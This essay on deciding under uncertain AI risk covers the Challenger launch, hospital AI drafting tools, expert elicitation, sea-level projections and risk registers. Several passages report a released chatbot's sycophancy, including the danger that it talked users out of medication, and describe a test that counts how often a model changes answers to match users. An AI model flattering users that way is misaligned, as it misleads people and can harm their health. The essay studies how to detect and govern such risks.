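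Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule "on the eve of launch", after 24 successful flights. The rule might have grounded the shuttle until April. His colleague George Hardy said he was appalled by the recommendation, though he wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's staff left the call for about half an hour to confer. A senior manager told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The staff then returned to the call, said the data were inconclusive, and recommended launching. A booster joint failed the next day, and all seven astronauts died.

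Lund told the commission that Thiokol had always had to show that it was ready to fly, but that night its staff were trying to show that it wasn't. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, observed that nobody could have proved that the seals would fail, because five of them didn't. A correct warning may therefore fail to meet a standard of absolute proof.

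The engineers did have some useful numbers. The managers on the call had looked only at flights with damaged O-rings, which had taken place at anywhere from 53°F to 75°F, with no obvious pattern. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, told the Presidential Commission that the second-worst leak of hot gas had come at about the highest launch temperature. The picture changed when the Presidential Commission added the flights without damage:

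| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance of finding damage on all four of the coldest flights, given seven damaged flights out of 24, would have been:

7/24 × 6/23 × 5/22 × 4/21 = 0.0033, or about 1 in 300

This somewhat overstates the evidence, because the commission knew the results when it chose where to divide the flights. The table also counts damage rather than failures, since every one of those shuttles returned safely. It therefore couldn't have given Boisjoly a probability of disaster at 26°F, but it would have shown that he was right about the direction of temperature's effect. The commission found that neither NASA nor Thiokol had done this analysis, although both already had the records.

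Boisjoly's warning was stronger than the one at OpenAI. He had a physical mechanism, photographs of soot from earlier flights, and a launch far outside anyone's experience. OpenAI's testers had a sense that the tone was wrong, and perhaps a name for it. A launch is also irreversible, whereas OpenAI could restore an old model in a day. But restoring the model would not undo a conversation that had persuaded somebody to stop taking their medication, and about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

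But the OpenAI warning would have been easier to check. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, and public test sets were available, so OpenAI could probably have compared the old and new models within a day or two. OpenAI's leaders also knew what the testers thought when they made their decision, whereas four senior NASA officials, including the launch director, told the commission they hadn't known of Thiokol's objections before the launch.

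### How often such warnings are right

One objection to acting on hunches is that they are often wrong. People retell these two stories because the warnings turned out to be justified, and nobody investigates when a tester feels uneasy and nothing happens. There seems to be no published count of how often testers' unease about an AI release proves correct. If a company holds a model and never releases it, it may also never find out what would have happened.

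A veto for every uneasy tester would certainly be unworkable. Suppose ten people test each release, and each of them, judging independently, has doubts about 10% of harmless releases. The share of harmless releases that at least one of them would stop is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

Requiring two objections would cut this to 26%, but it would also let through any fault that only one tester could notice.

How reliable a warning needs to be depends on what people do about it. Suppose the hospital's vendor offers a new version of the drafting tool, and a pharmacist who has tried it says the letters "sound surer than they should". A two-day check would cost $2,000. If the pharmacist is right and the hospital installs the new version anyway, the harm before anyone notices might come to $50,000. Refusing the new version would cost $30,000 in lost improvements.

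Two-day check: $2,000 ÷ $50,000 = 4%  
Refusal: $30,000 ÷ $50,000 = 60%

If the check reliably finds the fault, it is worth doing when more than 1 in 25 such warnings is right. Refusing the update is justified only if more than half of them are right. A committee that uses the same threshold for both decisions will either ignore pharmacist warnings that are worth checking or refuse updates that are probably safe.

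The hospital can also start measuring how often its experts' warnings prove correct, by recording each warning and who gave it before the outcome is known, then checking it after three months. Collecting enough cases for a reliable figure would take years, but even ten would be a better guide than each member's memory of the last false alarm.

### Fixing the grounds for a hold in advance

Mulloy had a reasonable objection to inventing rules on the eve of a launch. A limit introduced at the last minute can look like an excuse, and whether it survives may depend on who argues best. Writing down the grounds for a hold before anyone knows the results helps avoid both problems. For example, the hospital might hold an update if two testers independently describe the same problem, if one tester can describe a specific way it could lead to a patient's death, or if staff will use the tool in untested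 conditions.

A rule about untested conditions should have stopped the Challenger launch, and McDonald argued that night that NASA already had one. He understood that the motor was qualified only from 40°F to 90°F. Mulloy replied that the 40°F limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald thought this absurd, because such a large mass of propellant insulates itself and would cool by only a few degrees after hours of extreme cold. A written limit is therefore of little use unless it specifies which part might fail and which quantity matters for that part.

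People can also waive a written rule so often that it has no effect. In July 1985, after serious O-ring damage on an earlier flight, NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches. Mulloy waived it for six launches in a row before Challenger, and the officials above him didn't know the constraint existed. A waiver should require a written reason and the signature of someone senior to the person who wants to proceed.

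The main drawback of this approach is that it delays releases that would have been fine. It also handles surprises badly, since the people who write the grounds can include only problems they have thought of. OpenAI's commitment to consider qualitative signals is broader, but it doesn't specify how many testers must object or who decides, so managers could honour it by discussing a warning briefly and launching anyway.

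### Turning a warning into a short test

If a warning meets none of the written grounds, a quick test of that specific worry is usually better than a debate about the tester's judgement. Someone asks the tester for examples, works out what they have in common, and counts how often that behaviour occurs in the old and new versions. To test for sycophancy, an engineer could ask the same factual question many times, with the user stating a correct belief in half the prompts and a mistaken one in the other half, and count how often the model's answer changes to match the user's belief.

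To test the pharmacist's worry, the hospital could take 50 old cases in which an important test result was missing and count how many of the drafts mention the gap. The committee should set the minimum acceptable count before seeing the results. For example, if the current version mentions the gap in 45 of the 50 cases, the committee might hold back the new version if it does so in fewer than 40. The results would be ready in two days, and the decision would not depend on how well the pharmacist argues.

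A hurried test may miss what the tester noticed and still be given more weight than the warning. Mulloy cited tests suggesting that an O-ring would seal at 30°F, but they used a scaled test device rather than an actual booster joint. The person who gave the warning should therefore see the test design before the test is run and have one chance to say in writing what it would miss. The committee also needs to decide beforehand what to do if the result is unclear. If the update can wait, the sensible default is to keep the old version.

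### Acting when nobody can rule a danger out

Some dangers are too large for a two-day test to settle. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. Showing that a model can't do this is extremely hard, because a failed attempt may only mean that the testers set the task up badly.

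OpenAI acted before it had a definite answer. It based its conclusion on preliminary test results and expert assessments, and published it the next day. It tightened security, paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation. OpenAI didn't say how much these measures cost, but pausing work on an upcoming model is expensive for a company racing its competitors.

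Under this rule, the people who want to go ahead have to show that it is safe, as Thiokol was used to doing before the Challenger call. Applying the rule to every worry would paralyse an organisation, because hardly anyone can rule out a risk that has no test. So the rule should apply only when there is some positive evidence of a risk, such as Astra's strong results, and it should lead to extra safeguards instead of an automatic ban. People also need to know what would end the restrictions. OpenAI said it was still assessing Astra, but didn't specify what result would let it relax the controls.

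The rule also requires a threshold. OpenAI had one for cybersecurity but has none for the hazards on its research list, so it has nothing to rule out for them. A hospital can set a threshold for over-reliance before it can measure how close it is to reaching it. For example, it could decide that it must act if doctors miss one in five planted omissions.

### Acting on expected results

Waiting for measurements can also mean acting too late, even when the measurements are good. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of AI progress. Zinner (*Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026) notes that the policy applies if the company will "observe or expect" such a doubling. On 10 November 2026, in an amendment to its stock market listing prospectus, Anthropic said it had met the threshold based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall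 rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

Expectations are included because much of the evidence arrives late. By the time benchmark scores show that progress has sped up, the research behind the tested models is already over. Anthropic had admitted eight days earlier that it had in the past recognized a significant acceleration only after it happened.

In August, Anthropic reported that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration in the pace of research of less than a factor of two. METR, an independent evaluator that saw the unredacted report, calculated from its figures a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the twofold threshold hadn't been crossed by mid-July, but METR considered it plausible that it had. Nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so if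 a policy had required an observed 2.0 before acting, the timing would have depended on measurement error.

However, outsiders can't easily check a forecast. METR said Anthropic's redactions kept it from sharing forecasts for future models and other material. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could help other developers move faster. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't specify which models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. A company could use the same freedom to forecast good news. An organisation that acts on forecasts should therefore record each forecast, its range and the date by which observations should confirm it, and have someone independent read it.

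It should also decide the consequences in advance. Anthropic's policy includes plans for this stage, such as recording critical development work and using AI to look for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or AI systems. But on 10 November the company said it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied.

The hospital's monthly chart comparison is a lagging indicator too. The hospital checks only fifty letters for about every 1,600 it sends unchecked, and a missed cancer may not be discovered for months. If managers plan to raise the number of drafts each doctor signs per shift from forty to sixty, the committee can reasonably expect doctors to read less carefully. The committee could require the signing change before the new workload starts, then use the next three comparisons to check whether it was right.

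## Estimating risks that cannot yet be tested

A committee needs some idea of how likely an expected harm is before it can act, but the likelihood cell for an untested risk is often blank. Readers tend to use the numbers that are in a table, so a missing number can have the same effect as a zero. Sea-level projections had a similar gap for years, and the way climate scientists filled it is a useful guide to what estimates can and can't do.

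### The ice missing from the sea-level table

In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, projected how much higher the sea would be in the 2090s than in the late twentieth century. The IPCC's *Projected climate change and its impacts* (2007) gives a range for each of six emissions scenarios, which together span 0.18 to 0.59 metres. According to the column heading in the table, these figures exclude "future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". Some glaciers in Greenland and West Antarctica had recently sped up, but nobody had a model of the main processes that could send ice into the sea much faster. The projections therefore included faster ice flow only at the rates observed from 1993 to 2003.

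The IPCC said openly that it was giving no best estimate, likelihood or upper bound for sea-level rise. In the underlying science report, the IPCC (2007) worked out an example in which ice loss grew in step with temperature. This added 0.1 to 0.2 metres to the top of the range, but the IPCC said too little was known to judge how likely it was. A coastal planner who looked only at the tables could easily have missed the warning. The range in the IPCC's previous report, from 2001, had gone up to 0.88 metres, so the danger might even have seemed to be shrinking. The new figures were lower mainly because scientists had better estimates of how much heat the ocean absorbs, not because they had found the ice sheets to be stable.

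*Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users* (Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2023) points out that the first three IPCC reports also left rapid ice loss out of their tables, but for a different reason. They considered a large contribution from Antarctica this century unlikely. By 2007 the IPCC no longer felt able to call it unlikely.

Bamber and Aspinall (2013), in *An expert judgement assessment of future sea level rise*, filled the gap by asking 26 leading ice-sheet researchers for estimates. Fourteen answered in 2010, and 13 answered again in 2012. Their combined estimate of the ice sheets' contribution by 2100 was 29 cm, with a 90% range of 10 to 84 cm. Including melting glaciers and the expansion of warmer seawater, the total was 33 to 132 cm. That range is somewhat too wide because it comes from adding all the low figures together and all the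 high ones, but its top is more than twice the highest number in the 2007 table.

In a later elicitation, Bamber et al. (2019) found that the specialists' 90% range for total sea level rise by 2100 included more than 2 metres if emissions were high. The IPCC's 2021 report also used expert judgement, but kept it separate. Kopp and colleagues explain that it published a "medium confidence" range for processes that scientists understand fairly well, and a wider "low confidence" range that also drew on expert judgement and a model of collapsing ice cliffs. The Antarctic Environments Portal gives the current projection as 0.28 to 1.01 metres by 2100. According to the 2021 summary, quoted in RealClimate (2021), a rise approaching 2 metres "cannot be ruled out" if emissions are very high.

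Nobody will know until 2100 whether the specialists were right. Their upper figures also warrant caution because they were less stable than the central ones. Between Bamber and Aspinall's two surveys, the central estimate for West Antarctica barely changed, but the upper limit rose from 10.5 to 16.9 mm a year. The upper figures matter most because a sea wall has to withstand the upper end of the range.

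### How to ask specialists for a number

Expert elicitation is a structured way to get probability estimates from specialists where data are lacking. The structure is meant to prevent what happened at the hospital, where a committee pressed two senior doctors for a figure and they settled uneasily on 2%.

The organiser begins by defining the event so precisely that two people could later agree on whether it had happened. For example, the hospital could replace "Over-reliance causes harm", which is too vague, with "Between 1 April and 31 March, a patient dies or is permanently harmed because a doctor signed an AI draft that left out an important scan result."

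Next, the organiser chooses people who see different parts of the problem. Two senior doctors from the same department probably overlook the same things. A better panel might add a junior doctor who works nights, a radiologist, a family doctor who receives the letters, and somebody who has studied how pilots rely on autopilots. Anyone whose budget depends on the answer should give evidence to the panel instead of joining it.

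Each specialist then gives a low figure, a high figure and a best estimate, without hearing the others' figures. The low and high figures should form a 90% range, meaning the true value would fall outside it one time in ten. Many people find it hard to give a probability for a single event, so the organiser can ask, "If 1,000 hospitals used the tool this way for a year, how many would see this happen?"

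People tend to make such ranges too narrow. To find out who does, the organiser includes some questions whose answers the organiser knows but the panel doesn't. The hospital could take these from its own records, for example how many letters it had to correct last year. If there are ten such questions, a specialist's 90% ranges should contain about nine of the answers. Someone whose ranges contain only five is badly overconfident.

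Bamber and Aspinall had only four test questions and acknowledged that more would have been better. With four, a perfectly calibrated specialist has a 34% chance of missing at least one, while someone whose ranges contain the answer only half the time has a 31% chance of getting at least three right. They also gave credit for narrow ranges, because anyone can include every answer by making the ranges very wide.

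After this round, the organiser shows everyone the anonymous estimates and the reasons for them, and each person may revise their own in private. This is the core of the Delphi method. A specialist who said 20% may know of a near miss that nobody else has heard about, and one who said 0.5% may have misread the question. Anonymity makes it easier for a junior doctor to disagree with a consultant. The aim is to remove misunderstandings, and any disagreement that remains belongs in the register.

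Finally, the organiser combines the answers, and the choice of method can matter a great deal. Suppose five specialists give best estimates of 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 4% and 20%:

Median: 2%  
Average: (0.5 + 1 + 2 + 4 + 20) ÷ 5 = 5.5%

At $5 million per failure, the expected loss is $100,000 a year with the median and $275,000 with the average. If the committee has no reason to trust one specialist more than another, the average is the better basis for an expected loss, because it allows for the possibility that the most worried specialist is right. The register should include both figures and that specialist's reasons.

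Giving more weight to specialists who did well on the test questions can also change the answer. In 2010 and 2012, Bamber and Aspinall asked specialists how likely it was that recent ice loss was part of a long-term trend. With equal weights, the answer was about 60% in both surveys. With weights based on test performance, it was 34% in 2010 and 50% in 2012. Bamber and Aspinall concluded that the specialists didn't really know.

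The hospital would need about 34 hours in total, with six people spending three hours each and a facilitator spending two days. Having an AI model play the specialists would take less time. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop with 22 experts, describes some early results as promising but warns that the reasoning is circular, because the tool producing the estimates is the same kind of system as the one being assessed.

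### What 272 specialists said about AI

The largest exercise of this kind on AI risks is a Delphi survey led by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* summarises the results. Between September and November 2025, 272 specialists assessed 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 points among five levels of severity to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years.

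The scale covers ten kinds of harm. The full paper, by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, defines every level for each of them, including these three:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities |
| Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
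| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

The specialists gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years if governments and companies carried on as usual. When they assumed practical, cost-effective countermeasures, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%.

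These figures are alarming, but "catastrophic" covers very different outcomes. A loss of $100 billion would qualify, and so would the death of more than a million people. US agencies typically value a life saved at around $10 million or more, which would make a million deaths at least a hundred times as bad as a $100 billion loss. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent. They also warn against combining the 18 probabilities. The risks overlap, and the same event could count under several headings, so we can't treat them as independent and conclude that the chance of at least one catastrophe is at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%.

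The selection of specialists may also have pushed the estimates up, because people who worry about AI may have been more willing to take part. Only 163 (20%) of the 826 invitations that Saeri and colleagues could track led to a completed survey. Of the 272 participants, 214 (79%) finished all three rounds. Participants rated only the risks in their own field, so the number of people with relevant expertise ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Saeri and colleagues do not report testing participants on questions with known answers, and they caution that specialists may be less well calibrated than experienced forecasters.

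The scale can also introduce measurability bias. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may have focused on financial harm where it was easy to quantify, and may have found it easier to imagine a security disaster reaching the top level than a gradual social change doing so. Over-reliance ranked 20th out of 24 risks for severity, but eighth when all the specialists chose the three risks that concerned them most. One possible explanation is that over-reliance rarely causes as many as a million deaths. Another is that none of the ten kinds of harm covers people losing skills or judgement. We can't tell from the survey which explanation is right.

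### The ranking next to the benchmarks

The table below shows the five risks with the highest average severity. The last column is not part of the survey.

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, with 95% interval | Can a benchmark for models measure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | Partly |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | No |
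| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | Partly |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | No |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | Partly |

The intervals show how precisely the survey measured the panel's average, not how much individuals disagreed. Saeri and colleagues found sharp disagreement about how likely catastrophic outcomes were. Only 0.05 points separate first place from fifth, so the order within the top five means very little.

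"Competitive dynamics" is the risk that companies or countries race each other and release unsafe systems as a result. "Power centralisation" is the risk that AI concentrates wealth and control in the hands of a few. Benchmarks can't detect either risk because they test a model's responses to questions or tasks, and the model could be identical whether the world has one dominant AI company or fifty.

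Elsewhere, testing overlaps with what specialists fear more than the idea of measurability bias might suggest. False information made the top five, and hallucination was the main subject of the popular benchmarks that Prandi and colleagues examined. Developers also run their own tests for weapons-related and cyber capabilities.

The lack of a benchmark for the other two risks also doesn't show that people neglect them. Competition authorities and economists study market power with other kinds of data, and the survey didn't cover how much money or effort each risk receives or how well specific remedies would work. The comparison supports the narrower conclusion that a register listing only hazards with model tests would leave out two of the specialists' top five.

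A register can still include evidence about those two risks. It could record how many weeks developers spend on safety testing before each release, or what share of the world's AI computing power the three largest companies control. Both are imperfect proxies, but someone can collect them every year. The specialists also thought that countermeasures could cut the chance of a catastrophe caused by competitive dynamics from about 17% to 7%.

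### Breaking a scenario into steps

A specialist asked for the chance of a whole disaster has to judge many things at once. Risk modelling splits the disaster into steps, estimates the probability of each and multiplies the probabilities, as the Reactor Safety Study did for nuclear meltdowns. Here is an invented chain for the hospital, with figures chosen to match the senior doctors' 2%. Each pair of low and high figures marks a 90% range.

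| Step | Low | Best | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts a year that omit an important scan result, out of 20,000 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| The doctor signs without noticing | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Nobody else notices in time | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| The patient dies or is permanently harmed | 5% | 10% | 20% |

Best estimate: 20 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02 a year, or once in 50 years  
All low: 10 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.00125 a year, or once in 800 years  
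All high: 40 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.32 a year, or about once in three years

If the four estimates are wrong for unrelated reasons, some errors will cancel out, so the all-low and all-high results are unlikely. Each range runs from half the best estimate to twice it. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for the whole chain is a factor of 2^√4, or 4, in each direction, which gives 0.005 to 0.08 a year. But if one mistaken belief, such as overconfidence in busy staff, affects every estimate, the true range is closer to the all-low and all-high results.

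The steps can also depend on one another, which changes the best estimate as well as the range. A family doctor who receives the letter sees the same text that the hospital doctor signed, with the same scan result missing. If the chance that nobody else notices is 50% rather than 10%, the harm happens once in ten years rather than once in fifty. Each figure should therefore be the chance of that step happening when everything before it has already gone wrong.

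Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models assume that their inputs are independent, although this is rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Accounting for the link between every pair of inputs quickly becomes unmanageable, since five inputs have 10 pairs and ten inputs have 45. One alternative is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. But an event with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities, which is too many for anyone to estimate carefully.

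A simple chain is still useful because it shows which parts of an untested risk people can test. The hospital could estimate the first row by running the model on old cases, and the second by planting omissions in practice drafts and counting how many the doctors catch. It would still have to judge the last two rows. Staff may then keep refining the first two rows because they have data for them, even if most of the uncertainty is in the other two. Jackson and colleagues describe a similar problem in current practice, where the available data often determine what people quantify.

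*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, by Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), sets out a fuller version of this approach. Assessors start from a system's capabilities, its knowledge, and the tools and access it has, and trace how each could lead to harm. They also work backwards from possible harms to their potential causes, to find routes they would otherwise miss. They choose from broad probability bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of giving exact figures, and write down the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. The hospital could enter "1% to 10% a year, possibly a band lower" and attach the chain, so that a later reviewer who disagreed could point to a specific row.

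Wisakanto and colleagues accept that counting component failures won't work for AI, which was Khlaaf's objection to borrowing fault trees. Their bands rely on reasoned estimates instead. This answers part of the objection, but the result is only as good as the assessors' judgement.

Such a model also covers only the scenarios its builders included. The hospital's chain is about scans, but a doctor could just as easily overlook a missing blood test or an allergy. Jackson and colleagues note that many current models may therefore give only a lower bound on the total risk. A lower bound is enough to show that a risk deserves attention or to compare ways to reduce it, but it is a poor basis for declaring a system safe.

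### Do the numbers mean anything?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI have no sound basis and shouldn't guide policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash by counting past crashes, but AI has never caused an extinction, and no past event is similar enough to use instead. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from the laws of physics, but there is no comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can demonstrate skill at judging such rare events.

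The arithmetic supports them on that last point. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 50 unrelated disasters a 1% chance, another gives each a 0.1% chance, and none of the disasters happens:

First forecaster: 0.99⁵⁰ = 61% chance of seeing no disasters  
Second forecaster: 0.999⁵⁰ = 95% chance of seeing no disasters

The result favours the second forecaster by only about 1.6 to 1, although their estimates differ by a factor of ten. A good record on everyday questions may not help much either, because the skill might not carry over to events that have never happened.

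The usual reply is that a blank is also an estimate, because if the hospital spends nothing on over-reliance, it is acting as though the expected loss were too small to justify the cost of a fix. Leaving the cell empty hides that assumption from anyone who might challenge it. Jackson and colleagues add that a risk model can't be shown to be valid until someone has checked it against real outcomes, but waiting for those outcomes would defeat its purpose. The workshop didn't resolve this problem, but it suggested partial checks, such as testing whether the conclusions hold when the inputs change, and building several models with different assumptions. Two models might disagree about the size of a loss yet agree on which of three remedies would reduce it most.

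The reply shows that a decision involves some assumption about probability, but it doesn't show that a panel's number is reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is also much stronger for extinction than for most entries in a register. Hospitals have records of missed diagnoses, and staff can test some of the steps that lead to them, whereas almost every step leading to extinction is conjecture. A committee that has to include such a risk should give a range covering several orders of magnitude and favour measures that would be justified anywhere in that range. A figure such as 21.5% is more precise than the evidence behind it, so the decimal place is best left out.

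Different groups also give very different estimates. Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournaments in which the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was between 0.01% and 0.35%, far below the figures from their own panel. Definitions explain part of the gap, because one tournament set the threshold for a catastrophe at 800 million deaths and the survey set it at one million. "Superforecasters", generalists with an excellent record on other questions, also tend to give extreme outcomes lower probabilities than specialists do.

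Superforecasters have underestimated AI progress, so trusting their estimates is not necessarily safer. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which used the threshold of 800 million deaths, also asked about nearer events. It asked whether an AI system would win gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Superforecasters gave this about a 2% chance and specialists about 9%. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score.

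This weakens the case for preferring the superforecasters' lower estimates of AI risk. It doesn't show that the specialists' estimates of catastrophe are right, because a specialist could be right about how fast AI improves, including when it wins a mathematics medal, but wrong about how many people it will kill. More forecasts like this wouldn't settle the matter either, because they would all depend on the pace of AI progress, and anyone who misjudged that pace would be wrong about most of them in the same direction.

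Forecasts that can be checked soon are a way to test the people who estimate AI risks. In June, the hospital will compare fifty signed letters with patients' charts for the first time. Before then, each specialist can write down a forecast of how many important omissions the comparison will find, with a 90% range. The results will show which specialists were badly wrong about the part of the problem that the hospital can already see, but they won't prove that anyone's estimate of a rare disaster is correct.

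## Ranking measured and unmeasured risks in one register

Once specialists have given ranges for the untested risks, someone has to rank those risks alongside the tested ones. The ranking can depend more on how that person summarises the ranges than on what the specialists know.

### Four risks and several rankings

Take an invented company that runs a chatbot for the public and also uses it in its own offices. Its register has four risks, with losses in millions of dollars:

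| Risk | Tested? | Probability in a year | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic output | Yes | 0.5 | 2 |
| Data leak | Yes | 0.1 | 20 |
| Users' emotional dependence | No | 0.02 to 0.20 | 50 |
| Staff ceasing to check the model's work | No | 0.05 to 0.5 | 10 |

The untested risks have no single probability from which to calculate an expected loss. The company could treat them as blanks worth zero, or use the low end, the midpoint or the high end of each range:

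| Risk | Blank as zero | Low end | Midpoint | High end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic output | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Data leak | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Emotional dependence | 0 | 1.0 | 5.5 | 10.0 |
| Unchecked work | 0 | 0.5 | 2.75 | 5.0 |

If blanks count as zero, the leak ranks first and toxic output second. With midpoints, dependence ranks first and unchecked work second, with both tested risks below them. With the low ends, the leak ranks first again, toxic output and dependence tie for second, and unchecked work ranks last.

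Only the "blank as zero" column contradicts the specialists, since none of them thought either probability was zero. Even at the low end of their range, dependence is as large a risk as toxic output, so it should never rank below it.

The midpoint looks like a neutral compromise, but it assumes that every value in the range is equally likely. Specialists often think in multiples instead, so that "between 2% and 4%" seems as likely to them as "between 10% and 20%". In that case, the average probability is the width of the range divided by the natural logarithm of high over low:

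Dependence: 0.18 ÷ ln(10) = 0.078, for an expected loss of 3.9  
Unchecked work: 0.45 ÷ ln(10) = 0.195, for an expected loss of 1.95

Unchecked work is now just below the leak instead of above it, although nobody has changed their mind about the risk.

### Break-even probabilities

The company can avoid some of this by asking how likely an untested risk would have to be to match a tested one. This is the break-even probability, and for the leak's expected loss of 2.0 it is:

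Dependence: 2.0 ÷ 50 = 0.04  
Unchecked work: 2.0 ÷ 10 = 0.2

The specialists now only have to say whether the chance of serious harm from dependence is above or below 1 in 25 a year, and whether the chance of serious harm from unchecked work is above or below 1 in 5, instead of agreeing on a figure. Both break-even points fall inside the ranges, so the ranges alone can't settle the order. If the range for dependence had started at 1 in 20, dependence would have outranked the leak without further discussion.

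The tested risk needs a range too. If the leak's probability could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.15, its expected loss is between 1 and 3, and the break-even probability for dependence is between 0.02 and 0.06. The break-even probability also changes with the estimated loss from dependence, rising from 0.04 to 0.1 if that loss is 20 instead of 50.

### What a coloured matrix hides

Many organisations rank risks with a matrix, a grid that turns a rating for likelihood and a rating for severity into a colour or score. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, noted that people use matrices for everything from highway construction to terrorism, though little research had rigorously tested whether they improve decisions. Suppose the company uses these bands and multiplies the two ratings:

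| Rating | Probability in a year | Loss (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.1 | Under 5 |
| 2 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 5 to 25 |
| 3 | Over 0.4 | Over 25 |

The leak scores 2 × 2 = 4. Suppose the true probability of harm from dependence is 0.09. Dependence then scores 1 × 3 = 3 and ranks below the leak, although its expected loss of 4.5 is more than twice the leak's. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) illustrates this kind of reversed ranking with an example from Cox about fuel leaks and a US military standard.

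Cox's other main complaint is range compression, or giving very different risks the same score. A risk with a probability of 0.1 and a loss of 5 gets the same score of 4 as one with a probability of 0.4 and a loss of 25, although the second has 20 times the expected loss (10 versus 0.5). Colours make this worse, because if scores of 3 and 4 are both amber, the leak, toxic output and dependence at 0.09 all look alike.

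Cox warned that a risk matrix can do worse than chance when the frequent risks are small and the rare ones are severe. An AI register may well have this pattern, because tests are good at catching small failures that happen often.

A matrix also can't show a range. Unchecked work could score 2, 4 or 6 depending on where in its range the true probability lies, which would rank it anywhere from last to joint first. Someone has to put it in one cell, and the finished chart doesn't show that other cells were possible.

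Matrices are quick to fill in and prompt discussion. A company that wants to keep one can reduce the errors by making each band cover the same multiple, such as a factor of five, and adding the ratings instead of multiplying them. This makes reversals smaller, but two risks in the same cell can still differ by a factor of 25.

### Separate columns for size and evidence

A better register shows how large a risk might be in one column and how good the evidence is in another. The company's might look like this after seven specialists have answered the break-even questions:

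| Place | Risk | Expected loss (millions a year) | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emotional dependence | 1.0 to 10.0 | Weak: seven specialists, no test |
| 2= | Data leak | 1.0 to 3.0 | Fairly strong: security tests and incident records |
| 2= | Unchecked work | 0.5 to 5.0 | Weak: seven specialists, no test |
| 4 | Toxic output | 0.8 to 1.2 | Strong: benchmark and user complaints |

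The evidence column should not affect the order. Multiplying each score by a confidence rating would reintroduce measurability bias. If weak evidence counted for 0.3, for example, the midpoint for dependence would fall from 5.5 to 1.65, ranking it below the leak. Weak evidence doesn't make a risk smaller, though it is a reason to handle it differently, such as by studying it first.

The register also needs a rule for ranges that overlap, and the company should write it before anyone sees the results. If two ranges don't overlap, the larger risk ranks higher. If they do, each specialist privately says whether the probability is above or below the break-even point, where the two risks would be equal, and a two-thirds majority decides. Here, six of the seven specialists put the probability of dependence above 0.04, so it outranks the leak. Only four put the probability of unchecked work above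 0.2, which is less than a two-thirds majority, so it ties with the leak. All seven put it above 0.1, the break-even point with toxic output, so it outranks toxic output. The company can compare two tested risks on their best estimates.

Tied risks share a rank, and the committee starts with whichever has gone longest without discussion. Breaking ties in favor of the risk with better evidence would restore the bias toward measured risks, and breaking them in favor of the risk with the worst upper estimate would reward people for guessing high.

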